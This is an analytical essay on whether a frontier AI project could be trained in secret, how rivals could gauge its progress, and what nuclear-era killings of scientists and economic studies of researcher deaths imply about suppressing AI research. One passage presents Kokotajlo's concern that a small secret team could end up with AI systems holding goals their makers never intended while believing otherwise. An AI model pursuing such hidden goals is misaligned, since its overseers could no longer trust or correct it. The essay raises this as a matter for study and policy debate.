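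Even departures would be hard to interpret. If a government project hired 50 famous researchers away from the leading companies over a year, or about four a month, that would be about twice as many moves as the press has been reporting, and somebody would probably ask where they had gone. If it hired 50 ordinary staff instead, their departures would not stand out from normal turnover.

Fewer people also need to know about a project now that AI systems do a growing share of the research. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster and former OpenAI researcher, makes this point in AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, where AGI means a system at least as good as the best human experts at every cognitive task. He expects that only a few teams, the company's leaders and its security staff would know what the newest systems could do.

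A full copy of Los Alamos would be harder to set up today than the original was in 1943. Dean Ball, a policy researcher, told AI Frontiers that top engineers ordered to live in rural North Dakota would go to work for a start-up instead. By some counts, nearly half of top-tier AI researchers come originally from China, and a government might be unable to complete background checks on many of them. If a company began sorting its staff by who could get a security clearance, the people excluded would also wonder what the others were working on.

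But strict secrecy may not require a remote town. Sella Nevo, lead author of a RAND report on protecting AI models, told AI Frontiers that the most demanding level of security would apply only to small groups working directly with the frontier model. Most of the work in a laboratory doesn't need such access. If Nevo is right, even a very secretive project could leave most of its researchers living at home, which would make the project harder to detect by counting absences.

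### What else might give a project away

A contributor to *John W. Campbell and his Los Alamos Subscribers* repeats the physicist Richard Feynman's story about leaving Princeton for New Mexico. His colleagues had all left from other stations, but their equipment had been passing through Princeton for some time. When Feynman arrived at the station, the stationmaster was pleased to finally learn who it was all for.

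AI projects also need a lot of equipment. A large data centre is hard to hide, and its owner has to buy the chips from someone. This is the best reason to doubt that a state could build a frontier project from nothing without attracting attention.

Outsiders could see a data centre without knowing what it was being used for, much as the residents of Santa Fe could see that something was on the hill at Los Alamos. From outside, a training run looks much like any other heavy use of the same chips. Even the largest data centre that Epoch AI knows of has only about 3.5% of the world's AI computing power, so there is plenty of capacity elsewhere whose exact use outsiders don't know. A secret project that used part of a company's existing data centre wouldn't need a new building that outsiders might notice.

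Employees who resign and speak out are a more direct source of information. In September 2026, a researcher left Anthropic and publicly warned that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly (Center for AI Safety, *AISN #81*, 2026). By early October, the person who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports had also quit and called the company's culture "broken" (Digital Market Reports, *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns*, 2026). Both gave up extremely well-paid jobs to speak out, which makes it harder to believe that every member of a troubling secret project would keep quiet.

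But they were criticising how companies handled publicly known risks. Disclosing a classified project could mean prison, and someone willing to criticise a former employer may not be willing to risk that.

Companies can also discourage researchers from talking without any state involvement. In October 2026 OpenAI fired three safety researchers for what it called a "breach of trust" over sensitive information. The Associated Press (2026) reported in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* that the three contest this account and fear that the company's messages about the dismissals discouraged open disagreement. OpenAI denies that the firings were related to safety concerns or speaking out. The dispute was in the newspapers within days, and some colleagues who read about it may have become more careful about what they say.

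Nuclear history has no real equivalent of the outside evaluators who now work inside AI companies. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had given six staff of METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, much the same access as an employee. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November, describes agreements with METR and three other organisations. Each works within an agreed scope, and OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays in publication.

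An evaluator working inside the company would have a fair chance of noticing that a large share of its compute was going to an unexplained use. To hide a project from the evaluators, a government would have to get the company to leave it out of their scope or mislead them about it, and either would bring more people into the secret. But the arrangements cover only two companies, and they don't extend to government laboratories or to companies in countries unwilling to let evaluators in.

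### Hiding how far a project has got

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and several Chinese companies are openly trying to build more powerful AI. Their progress is usually the secret worth keeping, and outsiders can't infer it from missing researchers, because the researchers are still where one would expect them to be.

The United States made this kind of mistake twice in the 1940s, first overestimating a rival's nuclear program and then underestimating another's. In 1942 American scientists feared that Germany was ahead in building a bomb. It was well behind, but American intelligence established this only in 1944. The Soviet Union then tested a bomb in August 1949, when the American consensus had put the earliest probable date at 1953, according to Houghton (2013) in *The Principal Uncertainty*. A CIA estimate written less than two months before the test was closer but still ruled out a Soviet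 bomb before mid-1951, according to Jackson, Gallagher and colleagues in *Book Review Roundtable*.

In both the German and Soviet cases, the main uncertainty was how quickly the country's scientists would succeed, rather than whether a nuclear effort existed. Analysts had little evidence, so they relied on the country's general reputation. German physics had great prestige. Many Americans thought the Soviet Union was backward and doubted that a dictatorship could succeed at such a project.

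Houghton blames the later failure largely on organisation. Groves had run all atomic intelligence against Germany, and after the war the government broke up his system. Reviewers of Houghton's later book find this unconvincing, and they have the stronger case. American intelligence became confident about Germany only after it followed the invading armies and got hold of German scientists, papers and laboratories. Nobody could do that in the Soviet Union, however well organised the analysts were. Two of the reviewers add that the government had stopped listening to outside scientists, who might have questioned the official timetable.

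For AI, this suggests that access to the people doing the work is more useful than a list of their names, and the embedded evaluators have some of that access. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. No outsider could have learned that by counting researchers. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up, so the public had to take much of the reasoning behind the estimate on trust.

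Kokotajlo guesses that the public typically hears of a frontier capability three to nine months after it first exists. If progress has doubled in speed, a six-month delay now hides about as much progress as a year's delay used to. Such delays also make it harder to deter a rival by threatening to sabotage its AI project, because the state making the threat has to know when the project is getting close.

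It can be dangerous to overestimate or underestimate a rival's progress. Joshua Rovner, one of Houghton's reviewers, observes that overestimating the German bomb project did little harm in the middle of a world war, whereas missing a real bomb could have been a catastrophe. He adds that in peacetime a false alarm may start a war with a country that poses no threat, and gives the 2003 invasion of Iraq as the example. A state that hides its AI project's progress can't count on its rivals to assume it has made little.

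### Kokotajlo's case against secrecy

Kokotajlo thinks that if AGI is developed within the next few years, a company could train it in secret, unless the training needs something inherently public, such as learning from millions of conversations with customers. He opposes training it secretly, but expects the project's leaders to want secrecy because they would fear a public backlash, competitors who would race harder, and enemies who might try to shut them down.

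They would probably still tell the White House. If they hid the project from the president and an employee then exposed it, the government might shut it down. A president who already knew about it would be more likely to see the employee as a traitor.

As a result, Kokotajlo argues, a few dozen people would have to work out whether the most powerful AI systems in the world could be trusted, and an equally small group of executives and officials would decide what to do about their reports. He thinks this group would most likely end up with systems that did not have the goals their makers intended, while believing the systems had those goals. During the Manhattan Project, some physicists worried that the first test might ignite the atmosphere. They did the calculations, argued about it and concluded that the test was safe. Kokotajlo expects arguments with equally high stakes inside an AGI project,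 "only with fewer calculations and more speculation".

Even if the systems proved trustworthy, the same small group would hold unprecedented power. They might be tempted to use it to protect themselves, for instance from prosecution for risks they had taken earlier.

Kokotajlo used to think openness was dangerous because announcing a breakthrough would spur rivals on. He changed his mind partly because he came to believe rivals were already racing about as hard as they could, and partly because he expects China's government to find out anyway. He notes that the US kept the Manhattan Project secret from Congress but not from the Soviet Union. That is roughly right, although officials briefed a few congressional leaders in 1944, when they needed help with funding.

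He therefore wants companies to publish how capable their best internal systems are and why they think those systems are safe, while keeping the models themselves secure. He also wants at least ten thousand outside researchers to have monitored access to any model a company uses internally. He estimates that this would put ten to a thousand times as much brainpower into working out whether the systems are safe.

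This argument depends heavily on the claim that rivals will know anyway, and the historical evidence for that is mixed. The Soviet Union had informants among the physicists at Los Alamos, including the committed communists Klaus Fuchs and Ted Hall. Germany and Japan had nobody comparable and seem to have missed the project, even though a Cleveland newspaper published its location. China's government could be in either position, depending on how well it has penetrated the American companies, which outsiders can't easily judge. If it knows less than Kokotajlo supposes, publishing capabilities would tell it something useful, though still much less than Fuchs and Hall told Stalin.

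## What happened when states acted against scientists

Most of the known cases in which one state tried to suppress another's research concern nuclear weapons. Jordan and Whitlark's Georgia Tech article describes nearly 100 instances in which at least four countries acted against scientists in nine national nuclear programmes. The United States and Israel allegedly carried out the most attacks, and Britain and the Soviet Union carried out others. Since 1950, the scientists targeted most often have worked for Egypt, Iraq and Iran. Jordan and Whitlark conclude that removing experts may delay a country's bomb but is unlikely to end the programme, and could make the country want a bomb more.

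This is plausible but hard to test. A state that fears a rival's bomb enough to kill scientists will usually also be trying sanctions, sabotage and diplomacy, so if the programme stalls, it is hard to tell which measure was responsible. The data also leave out attacks that nobody noticed, such as killings that everyone took for accidents, so the cases that went best for the attacker may be missing.

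Even the known deaths are hard to count. In a talk at the Notre Dame International Security Center, Whitlark had earlier put the number of killings at 48. For Iran alone, she and Jordan count ten scientists who died in attacks between 2007 and June 2025. In *Significance of the Targeted Nuclear Scientists in the 12-Day War*, the Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington research group that follows nuclear programmes, counts six. Since specialists disagree on the number of deaths, they are unlikely to agree on how many months the deaths set Iran back.

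### Egypt and Iraq

In the early 1960s Egypt hired German engineers to build missiles that could reach Israel. Israeli agents threatened the Germans and attacked several people connected with the work. The campaign soon became public. In 1963 Swiss police arrested two people for threatening an engineer's daughter, and the scandal helped end the career of the head of Mossad. West Germany, embarrassed by the affair, encouraged the engineers to take jobs at home. Most had left Egypt by the mid-1960s, and the missiles never worked properly.

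This case comes closest to a success. Egypt depended on a small group of foreigners who had somewhere else to go, and hardly any Egyptians could replace them. But the missiles already had serious guidance problems, and the job offers may have done as much as the threats to get the foreigners to leave.

In 1980 Yahia El-Meshad, who led Iraq's nuclear programme, died violently in Paris. Wellerstein (2012), in *Assassination as Non-Proliferation*, had not come across the case before and wasn't convinced that Mossad was responsible. A year later Israeli aircraft destroyed Iraq's main reactor. Iraq responded with a larger, secret effort to enrich uranium, which employed thousands of people. Inspectors discovered its scale only after the 1991 Gulf War.

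Saddam Hussein's government had meanwhile imprisoned two of its best nuclear scientists. Jafar Dhia Jafar was released in 1981 and led the secret nuclear weapons programme. Hussain al-Shahristani refused to work on a bomb and stayed in prison for more than a decade. The programme continued without him and ended because Iraq lost the 1991 Gulf War.

### Iran before 2025

The United States first tried to draw Iran's experts away. In 2005 the CIA started a programme, which it called the Brain Drain, to persuade key nuclear officials to defect, and kept it secret for about two years. Miller (2007) reported in the *Los Angeles Times* article *CIA Has Recruited Iranians to Defect* that fewer than six well-placed Iranians had defected. Chotiner, in *What Did The Iranian Defectors Say?*, quotes the newspaper's finding that officials considered none of them essential. A former official from the operation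 acknowledged that Iran had replacements, but insisted that the defections had slowed the programme.

This puzzled Chotiner, because the defections came after 2005 and American intelligence had just concluded that Iran froze its weapons programme in 2003. The official most likely meant enrichment, which Iran continued openly.

Later accounts make larger claims. Another former officer told the journalist Daniel Golden that enough scientists had defected to hinder the weapons programme, and that recruitment became less urgent after the 2015 nuclear deal. Kevin Chalker, a former CIA officer, gave his account to the *New Yorker* in April 2026. According to SpyTalk's *An Astounding Tale of CIA Ops Against Iran*, he told scientists they would die if they refused to cooperate, and three-quarters of those he approached agreed. According to the extracts in Slashdot's *America's CIA Recruited Iran's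 Nuclear Scientists*, the American government denies ever killing Iranian nuclear scientists, and the reporter found no evidence that it had.

Chalker wanted to repair his reputation, and everyone who vouches for the programme's success worked on it. Scientists who agreed to cooperate may also have passed on information rather than left. Iran went from a suspended pilot plant in 2005 to about 19,000 installed centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, by 2015. The defections may have slowed that expansion, but they didn't prevent it.

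Defectors can also change their minds. Shahram Amiri, an Iranian scientist who had gone to the United States, said in 2010 that the CIA had kidnapped and tortured him. Sadjadpour (2010) doubted this in *Curious Case of Missing Iranian Scientist* because Amiri had been posting videos online during his supposed captivity. Amiri returned to Iran, which executed him in 2016.

Killings began while the recruiting was still going on. Between 2010 and 2012, attackers killed four Iranian scientists and wounded a fifth, Fereydoun Abbasi-Davani, who later ran the country's atomic energy agency. Tobey (2012), in *Nuclear scientists as assassination targets*, judged the likely benefits modest at best. He thought killings might delay a programme but wouldn't halt it, and could make inspectors' work harder. The Institute for Science and International Security, which takes a much more favourable view of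 the later campaign, agrees that Iran could manage these early losses in the long run.

If losing one person could have stalled Iran's nuclear programme, the death of Mohsen Fakhrizadeh in November 2020 should have done so. Many blame Israel for his death. He had led the Amad Plan, Iran's secret weapons project of the early 2000s, and then founded its successor, SPND. *We'll Go No More Enriching*, an Irregular Warfare Initiative essay in favour of continuing the campaign, credits him with understanding how every component fitted together.

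Within days of Fakhrizadeh's killing, Iran's parliament approved a law to enrich uranium to 20%, use more advanced centrifuges and restrict inspections unless the country got relief from sanctions. Agahi (2026), in *You can destroy a facility. What about knowledge?*, takes this as a sign that the killing led Iran to expand its nuclear programme. The law is some evidence for that, though the sanctions were a separate grievance. But the law dealt with enrichment, and Fakhrizadeh specialised in the weapon. Iran could have enriched more uranium while falling behind on bomb design, and outsiders would have seen only the enrichment.

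### The campaign of June 2025

Israel killed nine of Iran's ten most senior nuclear scientists on the opening night of the June 2025 war and the tenth within hours, according to Al Majalla's *Can Israel kill Iran's nuclear know-how?*. The Institute identified 19 dead in all. Eleven were on the Israeli military's published list of senior scientists. Their average age was 60, all had ties to SPND, and nine had worked on the Amad Plan.

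The other eight include an antenna specialist, the wife of one of the eleven, and an AI expert who may have died only because a building near his home exploded. The Institute could not link any of the eight to the weapons effort, so any lasting damage to the programme probably comes from the loss of the eleven.

The Institute argues that Israel did lasting damage. A programme that fears leaks tells each person as little as possible, so probably only a few people knew the full picture, and Israel killed several of them. In the same war Israel destroyed a copy of the programme's written archive, leaving any successors less to read. It also threatened a much larger group of scientists with death if they worked on weapons, which may have left fewer people willing to succeed those killed. The Irregular Warfare Initiative reports that Israeli intelligence thought possibly fewer than forty people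 had the combined knowledge needed to make a weapon, and puts the most specific knowledge in "perhaps a dozen minds".

An Iranian official said that hundreds of scientists could replace the dead. The president of Shahid Beheshti University, which lost five scientists, acknowledged that their deaths had left a gap that would take time to fill, but said it could be filled. Jordan and Whitlark note that thousands more scientists may be working in Iran. In Arab News' *Israel killed at least 14 scientists in an unprecedented attack*, the former American diplomat Mark Fitzpatrick expects the next generation of PhD students to be able to work things out from the blueprints.

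Both sides could be right if hundreds of Iranians know the physics but only a few dozen know how to fit the parts of a weapon together. Experts quoted by WHMI, an American radio station, think Iran can replace the scientists but will find their expertise harder to rebuild.

Some evidence in the Institute's own study suggests that the knowledge had spread further than the Institute acknowledges. The study quotes minutes from 2003, when the leaders of the Amad Plan were deciding how to shrink it and hide what remained. They decided to write down all their past work, keep their good staff, and bring into the open whatever they could explain as ordinary research. Ten of the eleven scientists held university posts. Abbasi-Davani, who died in the 2025 attacks, had supervised many theses, and the Institute believes he and his colleagues were training a pool of recruits for the secret work.

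The programme's leaders had more than twenty years to pass on what they knew, and they were trying to. They also had extensive written records. In 2018 Mossad took 110,000 documents from a warehouse in Tehran, according to Al Majalla. This is hard to reconcile with the Irregular Warfare Initiative's statement that none of the dead men's knowledge is known to survive in writing. Documents are still a poor substitute for experience because, as Al Majalla points out, an engineer can see what to build from a diagram but learns why it keeps failing through decades of practice.

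The average age of 60 is also ambiguous. Iran lost people whose experience it could not quickly replace, but many of them would have retired within about a decade, and Iran had to prepare for their retirement anyway.

Al Majalla's conclusion that Iran faces a delay of years rather than a permanent loss seems about right. It rests on a 1995 paper by the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi, who argued that the world could in effect uninvent nuclear weapons if designers stopped passing on their tacit knowledge. The break would have to last a whole generation, but Iran still has surviving scientists and students, and SPND's scientists visited Russian military research institutes in 2024.

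The survivors' work has probably suffered as well. Iran moved them and their families into guarded housing and replaced those who taught at universities. This may keep them alive, but it also stops them from teaching students.

### Separating the deaths from the bombs

The bombing mostly damaged Iran's ability to enrich uranium, while the killings mostly reduced its expertise in weapons design. In November 2025 Iran's foreign minister admitted that the country could no longer enrich uranium, according to the Irregular Warfare Initiative. The damage to the plants is enough to explain this without the killings.

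The deaths would affect weapons design, but it is unclear what work there was to delay. Arms Control Association's *Israel and U.S. Strike Iran's Nuclear Program* quotes the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, who said during the June war that he had no proof of a systematic Iranian effort to build a weapon. If there was no such effort, the killings made it harder for Iran to build a bomb in the future, and nobody will learn how much harder unless Iran decides to build one.

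The war that began in February 2026 made the two effects still harder to separate. Its first strikes killed the head of SPND. Salem and Shalev's *Before winding down the war*, published by CNN, reports that later strikes killed SPND's head of research and much less prominent people. An Israeli security source told CNN that the targets also included libraries, archives, laboratories, parts factories and "the ranks that could replace" the scientists. In *US-Israeli attacks damage 44 Iranian scientific centers* (2026), the Iranian state broadcaster Press TV cites an official who put the damage to universities and research centres at about $1.9 billion. When a department has lost its professor, its building and its suppliers, we can't tell how much of its delay is due to losing the professor.

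One of the dead, Mohammad Reza Kia, had almost no public profile beyond a few research papers and an inactive social media page. Israel had studied Iran's nuclear programme for two decades and stolen its archive, so it could identify obscure people as well as famous ones. Few states are likely to know as much about a rival's AI companies, but some might.

Outside estimates of the delay vary. In April the nuclear scholar Nicole Grajewski told CNN that Iran could theoretically produce a simple weapon within one to two years of the war ending. Iran had already lost most of its senior designers, but a simple weapon requires less of their expertise. In Ynet's *There's no single component* (2026), former Israeli officials say that Iran still has the uranium, centrifuges and expertise to rebuild. Ynet's *Five months into US-Israeli strike campaign, Iran's nuclear program remains a threat* (2026)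 reports that officials and nuclear experts think the campaign slowed the programme significantly but did not eliminate it. The Israeli nuclear expert Ephraim Asculai took the same view in November, in an interview in Cohen's *The threat from Isfahan* (2026).

International Business Times' *UN Nuclear Watchdog Cannot Verify Iran's Underground Nuclear Plant* (2026) reports that inspectors can't verify the plant or account for about 441 kilograms of enriched uranium. Iran's state media claim in Press TV's *Iran's nuclear industry will survive war and strikes* (2026) that the country's institutions hold the nuclear knowledge and will preserve it, but they would presumably say this whether or not it was true.

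Iran's motives may have changed more than its abilities. Al-Monitor's *Could Iran's nuclear ambitions harden as war escalates?* (2026) suggests that the case for building a bomb may be getting stronger inside Iran as the war goes on. That would fit Jordan and Whitlark's warning about resolve, but the deaths of scientists are one of many reasons a country at war might want a bomb.

### Cryptography in the 1970s

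Governments dominated cryptography, the study of codes and ciphers, until academics took it up in the 1970s. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford published a way for two people to agree on a secret key over an open line. A year later three researchers at MIT invented RSA, a practical system in which anyone can encrypt a message but only the holder of a private key can read it.

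The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications for the United States, did not welcome public research on cryptography. In 1977 an NSA employee wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers to warn that presenting such research at international meetings might break arms export law. The agency denied prompting the letter. Stanford's lawyers took the risk seriously, and at a conference that autumn the Stanford cryptographer Martin Hellman presented his students' papers himself to spare them legal trouble.

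In 1978 the US government imposed secrecy orders on two private encryption inventions, but withdrew both within the year after the inventors went to the press. The NSA then asked researchers to submit papers for review before publication, and in 1981 a committee of academics and officials recommended a voluntary scheme. Encryption research hardly slowed, and researchers in the field knew about the pressure. Export rules lasted longer, and into the late 1990s American companies often had to sell weaker encryption abroad. The government therefore delayed the use of new encryption methods far more than their discovery.

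Britain had meanwhile tried to keep public-key encryption secret. James Ellis of GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, realised by 1970 that it was possible. His colleague Clifford Cocks found what was essentially RSA in 1973, and Malcolm Williamson found the Diffie–Hellman method in 1974. GCHQ revealed none of this until 1997.

GCHQ kept the secret very well. The discoverers stayed silent for more than twenty years while others became famous for the same ideas. But GCHQ's monopoly on the methods lasted only about four years in one case and two in the other, because academics who knew nothing of its work found them too.

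### Soviet genetics

The Soviet Union was among the leading countries in genetics between the wars. Its best-known geneticist was Nikolai Vavilov, who built up one of the world's largest collections of crop seeds. Stalin came to support Trofim Lysenko, an agronomist who rejected the existence of genes and promised quick gains in harvests. The secret police arrested Vavilov in 1940, and he starved to death in prison in January 1943. Several of his senior colleagues had also died by then.

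Soviet genetics was still active after the war, and some geneticists openly attacked Lysenko's ideas. In August 1948, Lysenko announced that the Communist Party's leadership had approved his position. The authorities then closed laboratories, destroyed textbooks and, by a common estimate, removed about 3,000 biologists from their jobs. Genetics did not fully recover its official standing until after Nikita Khrushchev fell from power in 1964. In the meantime, some geneticists kept working under the protection of nuclear physicists, whom the state needed too much to offend.

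Killing the leading figures did less damage than closing the whole field of genetics. The Soviet state could close the field because it ran every university, institute and journal in the country. It had no such power abroad, where biologists in Cambridge worked out the structure of DNA in 1953 and researchers in several countries had deciphered the genetic code by 1966.

Unlike the ban, Vavilov's fate was not public. The Royal Society in London elected him a foreign member in 1942 without knowing that he was in prison. It learned of his death only in 1945, and the Soviet Academy of Sciences never answered its questions about when and where he had died. His colleagues abroad soon noticed that he had gone silent, but it took them years to find out why.

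### What decides whether suppression works

An outside state has the best chance of holding back a closed programme that has few experts and no outside source for what they know. In a closed programme, fewer people learn what each expert knows. When there are few experts, losing one removes a larger share of them. A programme that can't get the lost knowledge from foreign colleagues, rival laboratories or published papers has to work it out again.

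| Case | Closed programme | Few experts | Outside source of knowledge | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egyptian missiles, 1960s | Yes | Yes, mostly foreigners | Little once the Germans left | Programme failed, partly for other reasons |
| Iraqi bomb, from 1980 | Yes | No | Some foreign suppliers | Programme grew until the 1991 war |
| Iranian weapons design | Yes | Disputed | Possibly Russia | Probably a delay of years |
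| Public cryptography, 1970s | No | Yes, at first | Yes | Hardly any delay in research |
| Soviet genetics, from 1948 | No | No | Yes, but the state rejected it | Collapse at home, rapid progress abroad |

Soviet genetics is an exception because the state was acting against its own citizens and could dismiss all the experts, however many there were.

The effect of losing scientists also depends on when they die. Wellerstein argues that the United States probably wouldn't have had a bomb by August 1945 if Oppenheimer, Enrico Fermi and Ernest Lawrence had died in 1943 or 1944. If they had died in 1941, others could have replaced them, and their deaths in July 1945 would have mattered less because the work was nearly done. He therefore thought that critics were too quick to dismiss the killings of scientists in Iran as useless, although he opposed the killings.

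A state can't judge when to act against a rival's scientists if it doesn't know how far their work has got. During the Second World War, American intelligence sent Moe Berg, a former baseball player, to hear the German physicist Werner Heisenberg lecture in Zurich, with orders to shoot him if the Germans seemed close to a bomb. Berg decided not to shoot. Killing Heisenberg would have gained the Allies almost nothing, because the German project was so far behind.

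AI development is less vulnerable to the targeting of researchers than a secret weapons programme is, but more vulnerable than it was ten years ago. Frontier developers now share less, so more of what they know exists only inside the companies. A secret government project that told each person as little as possible might be harder to discover, but it would be even more vulnerable because it would depend more on the few people who knew the whole project.

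Even the low estimate of 150 core AI researchers is about four times the forty people said to hold Iran's weapons knowledge. The AI researchers also work for competing companies, so if one company lost its best people, the loss would probably put a competitor in the lead rather than delay the whole field.

The biggest difference between AI and the bomb is that AI developers have many more outside sources of expertise. Iran might have to look to Russia for help, and Russia might refuse. An AI developer that lost a team could hire from a rival, read DeepSeek's papers or download an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can run. It couldn't get the newest secret methods this way, but several companies working on the same problems would probably find many of those methods independently, as the academics did with GCHQ's.

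This evidence suggests that a foreign state that targeted AI researchers would gain months rather than years. A few months made little difference to the Iranian bomb, which has been a prospect for decades. They could matter much more in AI, where the best companies may be only a few months apart. Even a delay that historians of nuclear weapons would call a failure might therefore tempt a state.

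## How far progress depends on particular people

The estimate that targeting would gain a state months rather than years comes from a handful of secret weapons programmes, where the loss of scientists nearly always coincided with bombing, sanctions or war. Economists have better data, from scientists and inventors who died early of ordinary causes. They match them with similar ones who lived, then compare what happened to the people and fields around each group. A sudden heart attack has nothing to do with how well the victim's research was going, so any later difference is probably due to the loss.

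### The people left behind

*Superstar Extinction* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang, 2008) started with 10,349 elite American life scientists, roughly the top 5% of their profession. It identified 112 who had died suddenly at 67 or younger while still doing research, and followed 5,267 of their co-authors at medical schools. It matched nearly all of these co-authors to similar scientists whose star collaborators had lived.

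After a star scientist died, their co-authors' output, weighted by journal quality, fell by 5 to 8% and never recovered. The fall took three or four years to become statistically significant. Azoulay and colleagues suggest that the co-authors were still using the star's last ideas, and that some didn't feel the loss until they had to apply for a new grant.

Azoulay and colleagues conclude that the co-authors had lost a source of ideas that they couldn't replace. Co-authors suffered more if they worked on topics similar to the star's or if their star was heavily cited. The loss of a skill the team needed doesn't explain the results well, because the closest and most recent collaborators didn't suffer significantly more than people who had written a paper or two with the star long before. The star's connections to the main funding agency made no measurable difference.

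Inventors are probably a better comparison for AI researchers than medical professors are, since most inventors work for companies. Jaravel, Petkova and Bell (2018), in *Team-Specific Capital and Innovation*, linked American patents to tax records and studied 4,714 inventors who died at 60 or younger. Eight years after a death, the surviving co-inventors were earning 4% less than they otherwise would have, and their patent output, weighted by citations, was 15% lower. Few of the inventors who died were stars. The effect was largest where two people had worked together a lot, and Jaravel and colleagues think partners become more valuable to each other as they learn to work together. People who had only shared an employer with the inventor showed no such loss.

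*Filling the Gap* (Poege, Gaessler and colleagues, 2022) examined the unexpected deaths of 845 inventors in Germany. Co-inventors in general became somewhat less productive after a death, but those who had the same employer as the dead inventor did not. These co-workers were also more likely to be promoted and less likely to leave. Poege and colleagues think employers gave them more resources and better conditions because finishing a project depends on the people who already know it.

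A company can apparently make up for the loss of one inventor by reorganizing its remaining staff. This would be much harder after losing ten members of the same team, because the obvious replacements would be gone too.

Death is also the most complete way to lose a colleague. Poege et al. point out that inventors who change employers often keep exchanging knowledge with their old coworkers. If a state hired a rival's researcher, the coworkers she left behind would probably suffer less than these studies suggest, unless the new job cut her off from them.

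### What happens to the field

A star scientist's collaborators write only a small part of what their field publishes. In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (2019), Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin studied 452 elite life scientists who died between 1975 and 2003 while still active, about 41% of them suddenly. They divided these scientists' recent work into 3,076 narrow subfields and compared them with 31,142 subfields whose stars had survived. An algorithm grouped the papers by subject, so a subfield could include people who had never met the star.

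After a star died, papers in the subfield by the star's former collaborators fell by 20.7%, while papers by everyone else rose by 8.6%. The 20.7% fall is much larger than the 5 to 8% in the earlier study because it covers only work in the star's own subfield, and some collaborators presumably moved on to other subjects. Collaborators had been writing only about 11% of the subfield's papers, so total output still rose by about 5%, though the estimate is too imprecise to rule out no change.

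The extra papers were also unusually good. The number of papers by non-collaborators that reached the top 1% by citations rose by more than a third. Many of their authors came from other fields and drew on different literature. Azoulay and colleagues found little sign that stars had kept such people out by controlling grants or journals. Outsiders seem to have been reluctant to challenge a leading figure on her own subject. But fewer outsiders entered where the star's old circle was tightly knit or controlled access to funding and journals.

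This makes it harder for a state to suppress a whole subject, but it doesn't mean that such deaths are good for science. The totals leave out the star's own papers, which are the most direct loss. Azoulay and colleagues also warn against applying their results to "big science", where equipment costs so much that a handful of large teams make up the entire field.

Frontier AI now looks a lot like big science. A biologist with a better idea than a dead rival's can test it in her own laboratory, but hardly anyone outside the leading AI companies has the compute to do the same. Replacements for researchers lost by one frontier developer would therefore mostly have to come from within it or from one of the few other developers.

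### Losing many people at once

*Bombs, brains, and science* (Waldinger, 2016) compares the effects of losing scientists and losing buildings at German and Austrian universities. From 1933 the Nazi government dismissed scientists who were Jewish or whom it considered politically unreliable, and between 1942 and 1945 Allied bombing destroyed many university buildings. The losses varied widely between departments. Heidelberg, for example, lost 60% of its mathematicians but none of its physicists. This variation allowed Waldinger to separate the effects of the two kinds of loss.

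The government dismissed 15% of physicists, 14% of chemists and nearly 19% of mathematicians. Many were among the best in their fields. The dismissed physicists had received 64% of the citations to physics papers from before 1933.

Losing 10% of its scientists lowered a department's output by 0.2 standard deviations, a measure of how much departments normally differ from one another. Losing 10% of its buildings lowered output by only 0.05 standard deviations, and that effect faded. An earlier draft, *Bombs, Brains, and Science* (Waldinger 2012), reports that the bombed departments had recovered by 1961, while those that had lost scientists were still behind in 1980. It estimates that the dismissals led to 9,576 fewer papers in leading journals, about a third of what the affected departments would have published, and that the bombing led to 1,028 fewer.

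*Peer Effects in Science*, which studies the same dismissals, seems at first to contradict this. It found that the scientists who remained published no less after losing even very good colleagues from their own department. But Jaravel and colleagues cite a finding that losing an average co-author lowered a researcher's output by 13% in physics and 16.5% in chemistry. A working-paper version of *Peer Effects in Science* adds that PhD students did depend heavily on the quality of their department.

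Waldinger found that leading scientists attract other good ones, so departments that had lost their stars declined because they kept making weaker appointments. In the long run, losing a scientist in the top 5% did several times as much damage as losing an average one.

An AI company might suffer in the same way if its most admired researchers left, but it has other ways to attract people. A company that can spend over a million dollars a year on the average employee can recruit much more easily than a German physics department could in 1950. German universities also had to rebuild under foreign occupation and in a divided country. Waldinger checked that differences between the occupation zones didn't explain his results, but no statistical check can remove the differences between post-war Germany and present-day California.

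A mathematician could still work after a bomb had destroyed her department's building, but an AI researcher can't train anything without chips, so we also can't conclude that people matter four times as much as chips. Still, the pattern isn't confined to Germany. According to *War and Science in Ukraine*, the loss of people has lowered research output more than the destruction of buildings has in the current war.

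### Whether a skill can disappear

Most of the dismissed Germans kept working abroad, so their knowledge was not lost. The sociologists MacKenzie and Spinardi, writing about "uninventing" nuclear weapons, considered what would happen if knowledge were lost when the people who held it died.

Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi argued that designing a bomb takes judgement, which designers learn from experienced colleagues and from seeing how their designs perform. Anyone without this training would have to reinvent much of the skill, even with the blueprints. The spread of nuclear weapons gives this some support, since most later nuclear powers took longer than the United States had, although they knew from the start that a bomb was possible. Even the Soviet Union, which had the American plans, did not test a bomb until four years after Hiroshima.

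AI development clearly relies on some intuition, such as an experienced engineer's feel for why a training run keeps failing. Poege and colleagues describe this kind of intuition as virtually impossible for others to acquire. If the engineer left before anyone had worked beside her for long, her company would have to relearn what she knew, probably by wasting a lot of expensive computing time.

But the skill would be hard to eliminate altogether, because several companies train frontier models and each has many people who have seen training runs fail.

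Discoveries also tend to have more than one discoverer. In *Are Inventions Inevitable?* (1922), the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people had made independently, including calculus and the telephone. If Alexander Graham Bell had died young, we would probably have had telephones at about the same time. Such lists can't prove that everyone is replaceable, though, because they leave out any discovery that only one person could have made, if that person never made it.

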